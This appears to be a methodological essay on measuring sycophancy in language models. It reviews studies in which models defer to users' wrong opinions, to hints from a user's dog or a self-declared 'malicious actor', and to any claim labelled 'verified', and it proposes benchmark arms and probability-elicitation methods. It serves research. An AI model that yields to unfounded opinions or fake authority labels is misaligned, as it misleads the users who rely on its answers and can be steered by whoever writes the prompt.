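*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models with this benchmark, sampling at least 200 answers per question with and without a hint. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds of the suggested option by 5.89, which multiplies its odds by 361. The actual increase was 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B, a factor of 4.3, and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, a factor of 1.5. Both models moved towards the suggestion when the source was right 25% of the time, and even when it was never right. They moved away from an option when a professor said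 outright that it was not the answer (by 3.1 and 1.5 in log-odds), so they seem not to have inferred from the source's accuracy that the suggestion was wrong.

The models also moved by 2 or more in log-odds when the hint came from the user's dog, and by about 0.44 when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Larger models probably do better, since these have only about two billion parameters, but the result suggests a risk in testing only one reliability. A model that responds in much the same way to any stated reliability will defer too much to unreliable users, may defer too little to reliable ones, and will look efficient at some reliability in between. The researcher should therefore use several reliabilities and estimate *k* and *h* separately for each.

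Which ones to use depends on the model's own accuracy. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for the reliability above which a source makes a model more accurate:

(*G* − *P*<sub>w</sub>) / (*P*<sub>c</sub> − *P*<sub>w</sub>),

where *G* is the model's accuracy with no suggestion, *P*<sub>c</sub> its accuracy after a correct suggestion and *P*<sub>w</sub> its accuracy after a wrong one. If these are 70%, 95% and 40%, the threshold is 0.30/0.55, or 55%. The formula assumes that the model responds in the same way to good and bad sources, so it suits users about whom the prompt reveals nothing. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones. A user who is right 60% of the time may therefore be a useful adviser to one model and a nuisance to another, and the reliabilities in the test should lie on both sides of each model's own accuracy.

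The main objection to stating reliability is that real users don't give a percentage with their opinions. A model could pass this test by doing the arithmetic and still misjudge a user who just says "I think it's B". The test should therefore also include the same opinions without the percentage. The researcher can then look for the stated reliability that moves the model as far as the opinion alone does, which is the reliability the model seems to assume by default.

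### Giving the model a track record

A more natural method is to show the model how the user did on earlier questions. People can learn from such a record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to its accuracy within a few rounds. In a second experiment, participants weren't told the answers, because people usually consult a model about things they don't know. These participants had only indirect clues, such as advice that contradicted itself or something they were sure of.

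The same design works with the roles reversed, so that the model is the participant and the user the adviser. In the version with feedback, the prompt lists earlier questions, the user's answers and the correct answers. The version without feedback, which is closer to a real conversation, leaves out the correct answers, so the model has to judge the user by their answers to the questions it is confident about.

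A short record makes it harder to say what the model should conclude. If every reliability from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, a user who got 8 of 10 questions right has a 75% chance of getting the next one right, not 80%, and their true reliability could easily be between 48% and 94%. After 40 correct answers out of 50, the range is about 67% to 89%. So a model that discounts a short record may be behaving sensibly.

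The researcher also has to vary the users' true reliability. If every simulated user is right 80% of the time, one who got 10 of 10 is no more reliable than one who got 6 of 10. A model that trusts the first user more will appear to make a mistake, although it has drawn the natural conclusion. Sampling each user's reliability separately solves this, because users with better records will then usually be more reliable.

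A record in one subject may also not predict reliability in another. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a system that helps a model decide when to consult advisers. The system estimates each adviser's reliability with a Bayesian regression on verified past answers, giving more weight to answers to similar questions. A researcher could use a similar estimate as the benchmark for records that mix subjects. Finally, the examples in the record may themselves change the model's answer, so the researcher should measure the model's own forecast with the record in the prompt but without an opinion on the current question.

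### Using real people's opinions

Simulated users make whatever mistakes the researcher programs them to make. Real people tend to find the same questions hard and choose the same tempting wrong answers, and a language model trained on human writing may share those mistakes. The efficient weight for a user's opinion depends on how much the user's mistakes overlap with the model's, so researchers need real opinions to measure how much weight real users deserve.

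Some of the data already exists. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical cases, first unaided and then with a language model's help. Their unaided accuracy was 70.8%. A researcher could show those unaided answers to a model as users' opinions and run the outcome regression on them. (The answers given with help would be a poor choice, because they partly repeat a model's views.)

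However, the researcher can't choose how reliable real people are, and 46 physicians may not be typical of the people who ask a model for medical advice. The model also needs to be told something about them, such as that they are physicians or that they got 71% of such cases right. For most purposes, it seems best to run the main experiment with stated reliabilities, which the researcher can control, and to repeat it with real opinions. If the model is efficient with simulated users but not with real ones, it may be able to use a stated reliability but unable to estimate a real person's, or it may be failing to account for the mistakes it shares with real users.

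### The same claim from different sources

It matters who holds an opinion, as well as how reliable it is. The most thorough experiment on this is the study of in-context updating by Shapira and colleagues. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the main experiments, they used questions that the model answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible.

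Only the source of the claim changed: the user ("I believe the answer is"), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called itself. All could influence the models. Credible sources influenced them far more than the user did, and the user influenced them somewhat more than a friend or another ordinary person did. A user's report that a tool had returned the answer influenced most models nearly as much as getting the answer directly from the tool. They seem to respond mainly to how well supported a claim sounds, and less to how it reaches them.

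Their experiment on source reliability used stated accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90%. Models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, even though its answer was always wrong.

Shapira and colleagues then tested prompts in which the user disagreed with another source. In one version, a university professor favours one wrong option and the user favours another. They also swapped the options to make sure that neither was simply more tempting. When models abandoned their own answer, they usually sided with the more trustworthy source, often by a large margin. A model that simply agreed with users would have chosen the user's option instead.

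The researchers also tested whether the models agreed with users to get a good reaction from them. In one condition, the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. The models might have ignored the instructions about who would see the answer, so the researchers asked them comprehension questions and gave them a second task in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response. The similar effects are good evidence that models don't agree with users to get a good reaction in the current conversation. They are weaker evidence against the approval account of sycophancy, for two reasons. Both conditions included the statement that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have removed the incentive to please the user. And a model that learned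 in training to agree with users may keep doing so even when the user won't see the answer.

In the comparison where half of the claims were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of claims from the user and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. A perfectly selective model would have adopted 50%. With credible sources, Sonnet 5 must therefore have accepted at least 96% of the wrong claims, and Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. It is difficult to say which model made the larger mistake, because a real textbook that contradicts a model is right far more than half the time.

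Shapira and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and didn't mention other sources. For two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried steering the internal activations. In every group of models, these measures made models less likely to adopt the user's claims, but also less likely to adopt the same claims from credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models and 0.90 among the open ones. A developer who tested such a prompt only with uninformed users would see an improvement without noticing the effect on claims from credible sources.

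The researchers found part of the reason in the open models' weights. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with different examples. Deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections therefore depend on many of the same weights, but not all.

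### How much of the effect is due to the user

A friend's unsupported opinion and the user's are about equally good evidence. If a model moves further for the user, the extra movement is the best candidate for sycophancy in the narrow sense. Atwell and colleagues built their BASIL framework around this comparison. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, an action being moral, or a custom being acceptable in a given country. Each question came with a piece of evidence and in three conditions:

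- no opinion,
- a third party with a common first name, who expects the outcome, and
- the user, who expects the outcome.

Writing L for log-odds, as before, the effect of the opinion being the user's is

L(probability with the user's opinion) − L(probability with the third party's opinion).

Their standard for a rational answer applies Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities for the outcome, *X*, and the evidence, *E*:

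P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) / [P(*E* | *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* | not *X*)(1 − P(*X*))].

The Bayesian error is the root mean square difference between this figure and the one the model gives. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds, then how much the user's opinion changed the Bayesian error compared with no opinion. The last two columns separate cases in which the model had already moved too far on the evidence from those in which it had not moved far enough.

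| Model | Third party vs no opinion | User vs third party | User vs no opinion | Change in error, all cases | Had updated too much | Had updated too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | +0.059 | +0.072 | −0.200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 | +0.037 | +0.213 | −0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 | −0.032 | +0.081 | −0.355 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.168 |
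| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 | −0.012 | +0.097 | −0.104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 | +0.004 | +0.032 | −0.091 |

(These figures come from asking each model once for a percentage, and other ways of asking give somewhat different ones. The two partial shifts don't always add up to the total.)

The user's opinion would move Llama 3.2 1B from 50% to 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 50% to 54%. Every model moved significantly further for the user than for the third party, but the ratio between the two shifts varied a lot. GPT-4o-mini moved almost as far for the third party as for the user, as the updating account would predict. The two Llama models moved only for the user, which looks much more like sycophancy. Without the third-party comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B would have ranked fairly close together.

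Yielding to the user reduced models' error when they had updated too little on the evidence, in Mistral's case by 0.355, and increased it when they had updated too much. The direction of these effects is not very surprising, because the opinion always favoured the outcome, and so did the evidence in most cases. If a model's probability is already too high, raising it moves it further from the benchmark, and if it is too low, raising it moves it closer unless it overshoots. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Over all cases, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and only the two Llama models had a significant increase in error. A better design would include users who expect the outcome not to happen, because otherwise a model that gives higher probabilities whenever the prompt gets longer would appear to be deferring.

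The benchmark's main limit is that a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Suppose a model gives an outcome a prior probability of 20%, and gives the evidence a probability of 60% if the outcome is true and 30% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives 33%. If the model first answers 33% but moves to 50% because the user is confident, its Bayesian error rises from zero to 0.17. But if such outcomes happen 70% of the time, its expected Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.25. Atwell and colleagues are clear that their method tests coherence and doesn't require calibrated models, which lets them study moral questions with no answer key. A test of efficient weighting needs outcomes, because we can't tell from the model's probabilities how much the user knows.

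One of their training experiments shows why both comparisons are necessary. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, its extra movement for the user over the third party fell from 1.163 to 0.120. Much of that drop came from the model moving more for the third party, from −0.042 before training to 0.657 after. Its total movement for the user, compared with no opinion, fell only from 1.161 to 0.776.

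### The word "verified"

Some models resist users well but give in to anything that sounds official. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note saying that, according to "the verified source", the answer was a particular wrong one. In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. They also replaced the source with a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The last two columns give the increase in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points:

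| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | Increase with the source | Increase with the expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

On a sycophancy benchmark that used only the expert user, Grok-4.20 would get a nearly perfect score. The other three models, Qwen3.5-27B and two versions of OLMo, responded to the source and the user more similarly.

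Whether this is over-deference depends on what "verified" means. If it means that the source is right 99% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time should switch almost whenever they disagree, and Grok's behaviour would be close to ideal. If the word means nothing, Grok should have ignored it. The prompts didn't define it, and the flip rates cover only wrong notes, so they can't show whether Grok deferred too much. Kumar and Chopra recommend that future tests also measure whether models use correct evidence. Gemini's 0.6% isn't necessarily a good result either. Gemini was right on about 97% of the questions for which its answer could be scored, so it had little to gain from switching on this set, but switching as rarely on harder questions could leave it with more wrong answers.

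Anyone can type the word "verified". Kawada and Kellis argue formally that if a model judges where a message came from only by its text, whoever can write that text receives all the extra trust the model gives to the real source. People have a related weakness. In the physician study, a supporting citation raised the share of correct recommendations that physicians adopted from 34% to 77%, but it lowered the share of incorrect ones that they resisted from 92% to 35%. An efficiency test should therefore give opinions labeled "expert" or "verified source" the same stated reliability as an ordinary user's. If the model still moves further toward the labeled opinions, it is responding to the label rather than the stated reliability.

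Kumar and Chopra argue that deference to sources and agreement with users are separate failures. In three open models, they removed the direction in the internal activations that corresponded to a source's endorsement. This reduced agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the direction for a user's endorsement reduced it by at most 11. These results can be reconciled with Shapira and colleagues' finding that the two behaviours rise and fall together. The two directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, and the weights in Shapira and colleagues' study overlapped by only a third, which leaves room for differences. Plausibly, models have a general tendency to accept claims, with smaller adjustments for who makes them. A result for users doesn't carry over to sources, so the test needs to include both.

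### How the opinion is worded

Small differences in wording can be as large as the effects a researcher wants to measure. SycEval reported that models yield more to objections that come before their answer than to objections that come after it, by 61.75% to 56.52% on its mathematics problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* traces part of this gap to the templates. For the two weakest kinds of objection, the version that came before the answer named an alternative answer, while the version that came after it only said that the model was wrong. The audit added the missing version, an objection after the answer that also names an alternative. It then measured the follow rate, which is how often the model's final answer matches the one the user has in mind. The effects below are in percentage points:

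| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before instead of after, with an answer named in both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 49.5 points, with the largest increase in Llama's free-form answers to the simplest objection. When both versions named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of the five conditions. This comparison may still not isolate timing, because in the multiple-choice tests the objection before the answer was a question asking why a given option was correct, which isn't quite an opinion.

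The naming effect is partly unavoidable, since a model can't follow an answer it hasn't been shown. It can also be beneficial. For Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions, naming an answer raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 42.4%, while the share of right answers it gave up stayed at 1% to 2%. For Qwen2.5-3B, corrections rose from 12.1% to 77.8%, but the share of right answers it gave up also rose, from 18.5% to 43.5%. A pooled follow rate would make both look like increases in sycophancy. In an efficiency test, "Are you sure?" belongs in a separate arm because it doesn't state an opinion, which leaves no *u* to put in the regressions.

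Benchmarks often tell the model to answer with a single letter so that a program can grade it, and the audit found that the placement of this instruction also affects how often models yield. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B yield 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same items. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, but when the researchers moved an identical instruction in SycEval's free-form test, Llama-3.1-8B still yielded 5.1 points less often, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed. All of these are small open models, and frontier models may be less sensitive. Still, the placement of an instruction unrelated to opinions could change the result of a comparison between models.

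No single wording is the most persuasive for every model. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open models how confident climate scientists are in various claims, with a user who always contradicted the official assessment. When the user cited leading climate scientists, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.3%, but Llama-3's only from 31.8% to 28.3%. A sceptical "Are you sure?" lowered Llama-3's accuracy much more, to 14.7%. A benchmark that used only one of these wordings would have misjudged one of the two models. The best way to avoid this is to write several versions of each opinion and assign them to questions at random, as Shapira and colleagues did with at least three versions for most sources.

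### Arms to run

Each of these problems can be solved by adding a condition, or arm, that differs from the main one in a single respect. The most important arm contains no opinion. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models find their way across grid maps. The models reached the goal in 78.8% of runs with helpful advice and 3.8% with misleading advice. These figures don't show how much the misleading advice hurt, because the models might also have failed without it. On a further 96 maps, they added runs without advice. Command A's success rate was 18.75 percentage points lower with misleading advice than with none, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 13.54 points lower.

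Repeating the question without an opinion is also useful, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. If a model changes 8% of its answers when the question is repeated and 20% when a user disagrees, the disagreement accounts for only about 12 of the 20 percentage points.

| Arm | What the model sees | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast | The question alone | Measuring *m* |
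| Repeat | The question alone, in another new conversation | Finding how much answers vary without any opinion |
| Filler | The question and an irrelevant sentence as long as an opinion | Finding the effect of extra text |
| User, reliability stated | A user's opinion with a true reliability, for example 25%, 50%, 80% or 95% | Comparing *k* with *h* at each level |
| User, reliability not stated | The same opinions without the number | Finding what reliability the model assumes |
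| Third party | The same opinions and reliabilities, attributed to someone else | Finding the extra weight given to the user |
| Labelled source | The same opinions and reliabilities, attributed to an expert or a "verified source" | Finding the extra weight given to the label |
| Doubt only | "Are you sure?" after the model's answer, with no alternative | Separating pressure from information |
| Follow-up | The user's opinion after the model has answered | Finding whether the model treats opinions differently once it has committed itself |
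| Track record | The user's earlier answers, with and without the correct ones | Testing whether the model can learn reliability |
| Real opinions | Answers that people gave without help from an AI | Including the mistakes that people and models share |

The follow-up arm can't replace the main one. Shapira and colleagues compared the two formats using the same question and the same wrong suggestion, and found a correlation of only 0.49 between adopting the suggestion in one format and adopting it in the other. The follow-up arm also needs its own control, in which the user asks again without giving an opinion, because a second request may itself suggest that something was wrong.

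All arms should use the same questions and put the formatting instructions in the same place. The opinions should sometimes agree with the model's first answer, as they will if the researcher draws them at random. A researcher who can run only four arms should choose the model's own forecast, the repeat, the user with stated reliability and the third party.

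## Measuring the model's own forecast and its final forecast

The regressions need two probabilities from the model for each question, *m* and *f*, and the method of getting them can affect the result. When Atwell and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 1B for a probability once and took its most likely reply, the user's opinion shifted the probability by 1.161 in log-odds. When they asked five times and let the replies vary, the shift was 0.505. A difference that large could reverse the result of an efficiency test.

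### Four ways to get a probability

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the researcher can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly. The researcher can also ask the model to state a number, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. A fourth method is to ask the model to predict its own answers, with a question such as "If you were asked 10 times, how many times would you say that this is true?"

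*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared versions of the first three methods on four text classification tasks with Qwen3-32B. Cost in the table is relative to asking for the answer alone. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

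| Method | Cost | Calibration error | Discrimination | Share of answers on the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 1.0 | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0% |
| Stated number | 1.7 | 0.235 | 0.661 | 92% |
| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 1.7 | 0.234 | 0.670 | 1% |
| Numbers for the two likeliest answers | 2.3 | 0.202 | 0.689 | 93% |
| Agreement among four samples | 4.0 | 0.296 | 0.573 | 100% |
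| Average of four stated numbers | 6.8 | 0.238 | 0.678 | 45% |
| Random numbers | 1.0 | 0.223 | 0.482 | 0% |

Random numbers had a lower calibration error than every method but one, although they contain no information about which answers are right. Calibration error is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method. It is also easier to fix than missing information, because a researcher can recalibrate confidences that are too high but can't add information that the confidences lack.

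The most common problem with stated numbers is that they bunch at a few values. On one task, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. If a user's opinion moves such a model's confidence from 93% to 96%, it may output 95% both times, and the movement regression will record no movement. Merdjanovska and colleagues fix this by averaging over the digits the model might have written. If the model gives the first digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second digit is certainly 5, its confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91%. This requires no extra model calls, but it does require token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return.

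Stated confidence also depends heavily on how it is elicited. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. The pairwise rank correlations between the three measures were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The number was 90 or higher in 87% of cases. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two thirds sure. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

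Sampling did better in that study. Ghosh and colleagues measured resolution, which is how well a confidence score separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Agreement among ten samples had twice the resolution of the verbal labels (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), despite a larger calibration error. But ten samples take about ten times as much compute and still give only a rough probability. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which falls to 5 points with a hundred samples. Agreement can also be high because a model keeps making the same mistake.

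Earlier comparisons disagree about which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues found stated numbers better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated numbers, and Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions. The paper itself finds that the ranking can change with how one measures it, even for the same answers.

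Of these researchers, only Atwell and colleagues tried the fourth method, and only they compared methods with and without an opinion in the prompt. The first three columns of the table give the Bayesian error, their measure of how far a model's probabilities depart from Bayes' rule, averaged over six models. The last two columns give Brier scores for the models' probabilities before they saw any evidence or opinion.

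| Method | Error, no opinion | Error, third party's opinion | Error, user's opinion | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Five stated numbers | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Prediction of own answers | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Asking a model to predict its own answers is clearly the worst way to measure its forecast, and it can reverse the conclusion about whether a user's opinion helps. When Llama 3.2 1B stated a number, the user's opinion raised its error from 0.31 to 0.37, but when it predicted its own answers, the same opinion lowered its error from 0.42 to 0.22. None of the raw Brier scores is good, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

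For most tests, the best choice is probably the digit-weighted number if token probabilities are available, and the average of several stated numbers if they are not. The researcher should measure *m* and *f* with the same method.

### Hiding the first answer from the model

The researcher also has to decide whether the model should see its first answer when it gives its final one. Kumaran and colleagues tested both versions by asking Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first choice or replaced it with "xx". Advice from another model opposed that choice, agreed with it or was also blanked out, and that model's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

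Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice and 13.1% of the time when it could, averaged over every kind of advice. The table shows the results for advice that opposed the first choice. The confidence gap is the model's final confidence in its first choice minus the confidence that Bayes' rule implies, so a negative gap means the advice moved the model too far.

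| Model | Changed answer, first choice hidden | Changed answer, first choice shown | Confidence gap, hidden | Confidence gap, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

Gemma 3 27B gives opposing advice far too much weight, but it also becomes more confident in its first choice just because the prompt displays it. These two large mistakes happen to cancel, so a researcher who tested the model only with its first choice displayed would conclude that it weighs opposing advice almost perfectly. The second mistake is easiest to observe without any advice. In that condition, seeing its own choice left Gemma 3 12B overconfident by 0.21 on average, although the prompt contained no new information, and the model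 never changed its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for this attachment. Simple copying is unlikely, because when they displayed a wrong answer to a trivial question about even numbers, Gemma usually corrected it. Nor does it seem to be a preference for information in the prompt over remembered facts, since the effect was just as large for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. But when they told Gemma that the displayed answer came from another model, the effect disappeared: it changed the answer 33.2% of the time with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. The attachment seems to be to its own answers in particular. (The prompt in that version also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have contributed.)

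Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o all overweighted opposing advice much more than agreeing advice. Their movements after opposing advice were 2.58, 3.40 and 2.44 times the Bayesian amount, respectively, compared with 1.10, 1.26 and 1.08 times after agreeing advice. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are oversensitive to contradiction in particular, and argue that sycophancy would make a model overweight agreement too.

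The probability scale exaggerates this asymmetry because a model that is already confident has little room to become more so. Suppose a model is 90% sure and an adviser is 80% accurate. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to 97.3% and opposition should lower it to 69.2%. A model that counts the advice twice would instead move to 99.3% or 36%, so its movement would be 1.3 times the correct size for agreement and 2.6 times for opposition. If it had started at 75%, the ratios would be 1.3 and 1.8. Equal overweighting could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it, and comparing movements in log-odds would show how much.

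This is the main reason to record *m* and *f* in separate conversations. If the first answer is visible, as it is in the follow-up arm, *k* also includes the model's tendency to stick to that answer, so that arm needs its own estimate of *k*.

The experiment also indicates roughly how often answers change when no opinion is given. With its first choice hidden and no advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer about 12% of the time, and GPT-4o 35.2% of the time. If GPT-4o changed 40% of its answers after seeing a user's opinion, that would therefore be hardly any evidence of deference.

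### Confidence in an answer that looks like the model's own

Many researchers measure confidence by showing the model an answer and asking how likely it is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that the result depends on whose message contains the answer. They presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions either as the model's own previous message or as part of the user's message. Six open models were more confident in an option when it appeared as their own. The gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the token "true", 18 points when they asked for a percentage and 27 points when they asked for a verbal rating. For GPT-5.2, the gaps on the same measures were 8, 11 and 22 points.

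The researchers wrote these answers into the conversation themselves, including ones the model would never have given, so the models lacked the usual reason for extra confidence in one's own answer, which is that one presumably had grounds for it. Only one of the four options could be right, but the models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

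Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's message, which improved calibration. This is good general advice, but in a test of deference, an answer in the user's message may count as an opinion. It is safer to ask for the probabilities of all the options in one reply and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the researcher must ask about a single answer, that answer should appear in the same place for *m* and *f*. Otherwise the two could differ by 18 points even when the user gives no opinion.

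The same problem may explain a strange result from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues' *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025). They challenged models' answers and checked whether the models kept their confident answers more often than their unconfident ones. For each model and dataset, they divided the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that the model kept. The correlation should be close to 1. For GPT-4o, it averaged 0.84 across four datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, it was −0.89, which means the model generally gave up confident answers more often than unconfident ones.

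That figure comes from token probabilities. When Pal and colleagues measured the same model's confidence by taking 100 samples per question, the correlation was +0.64. For the token probabilities they had asked the model whether "the answer you have stated" was true, which is the format that inflates confidence. So Llama may have been defending its answers fairly sensibly while the token probabilities misrepresented how sure it was. (With only ten groups, a correlation between about −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, which covers several of the other odd results, such as −0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on graduate-level science questions.)

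A model may also not act on the probability it states. Pal and colleagues had models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured. If the measure of *m* has little to do with what the model acts on, the regressions will describe the measure instead of the model. An easy precaution is to check that *m* predicts which answers the model keeps.

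### Giving the model the same room to reason

A user's pushback can appear to help or harm a model's accuracy depending on how long the model's reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) read a model's first answer directly from its token probabilities, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model write a reply of limited length, and then read its final answer. With replies of at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points (within the margin of error). With up to 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the shorter limit and rose by 3.8 with the longer one.

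Whether pushback helps depends on both rates and on how often the first answer was right. It raises accuracy if the share of right first answers is below

correction rate / (correction rate + rate of giving up right answers).

For Qwen3-4B this threshold was 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones, and 66% of its first answers were right.

Lee concludes that sycophancy tests should allow full replies. But the experiment doesn't show that the pushback caused the gains, because the model had no chance to reason before its first answer. The model might have corrected just as many mistakes if it had written 1,024 tokens without any pushback. The experiment lacks a control that replaces the pushback with a neutral request to think the question through.

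This matters a great deal for the regressions, because extra reasoning can look like deference. Return to the footbridge example, in which the model's own errors have a variance of 300 and the user's a variance of 100. Suppose that the model ignores the user completely, but that reasoning before its final answer halves each of its errors. Its forecasts will then move towards the truth, and so on average towards the user, who is fairly accurate. The movement regression will report that the model gives the user a weight of

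(0.5 × 300) / 400 = 0.375,

when the true weight is zero. The model must therefore have the same instructions and the same reply limit for *m* as for *f*.

Very short replies can also hide deference. When Lee made OLMo-2 7B begin its reply with "The answer is (", it never changed its answer, but with full replies it abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers. Recording which replies reach the token limit is also useful. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7% of its correct answers when its reply was cut off, compared with 12.4% when it finished.

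### What random variation does to the slopes

A model may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Let *m* and *k* now refer to its underlying forecast, the average over many repetitions. Let *N*<sub>f</sub> and *N*<sub>m</sub> be the variances of the random noise in a single measurement of *f* and of *m*. As before, *V*<sub>d</sub> is the variance of *u* − *m*, which is 400 in the footbridge example.

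Noise in *f* pushes up the slope in Chen and Jiang's regression of *f* − *z* on *f* − *u*, sometimes by a lot. If *e* is the noise, then

*f* − *u* = *k*(*m* − *u*) + *e*, and the expected value of *f* − *z* is (*k* − *h*)(*m* − *u*) + *e*.

The slope is then no longer 1 − *h*/*k* but

[*k*(*k* − *h*)*V*<sub>d</sub> + *N*<sub>f</sub>] / [*k*²*V*<sub>d</sub> + *N*<sub>f</sub>].

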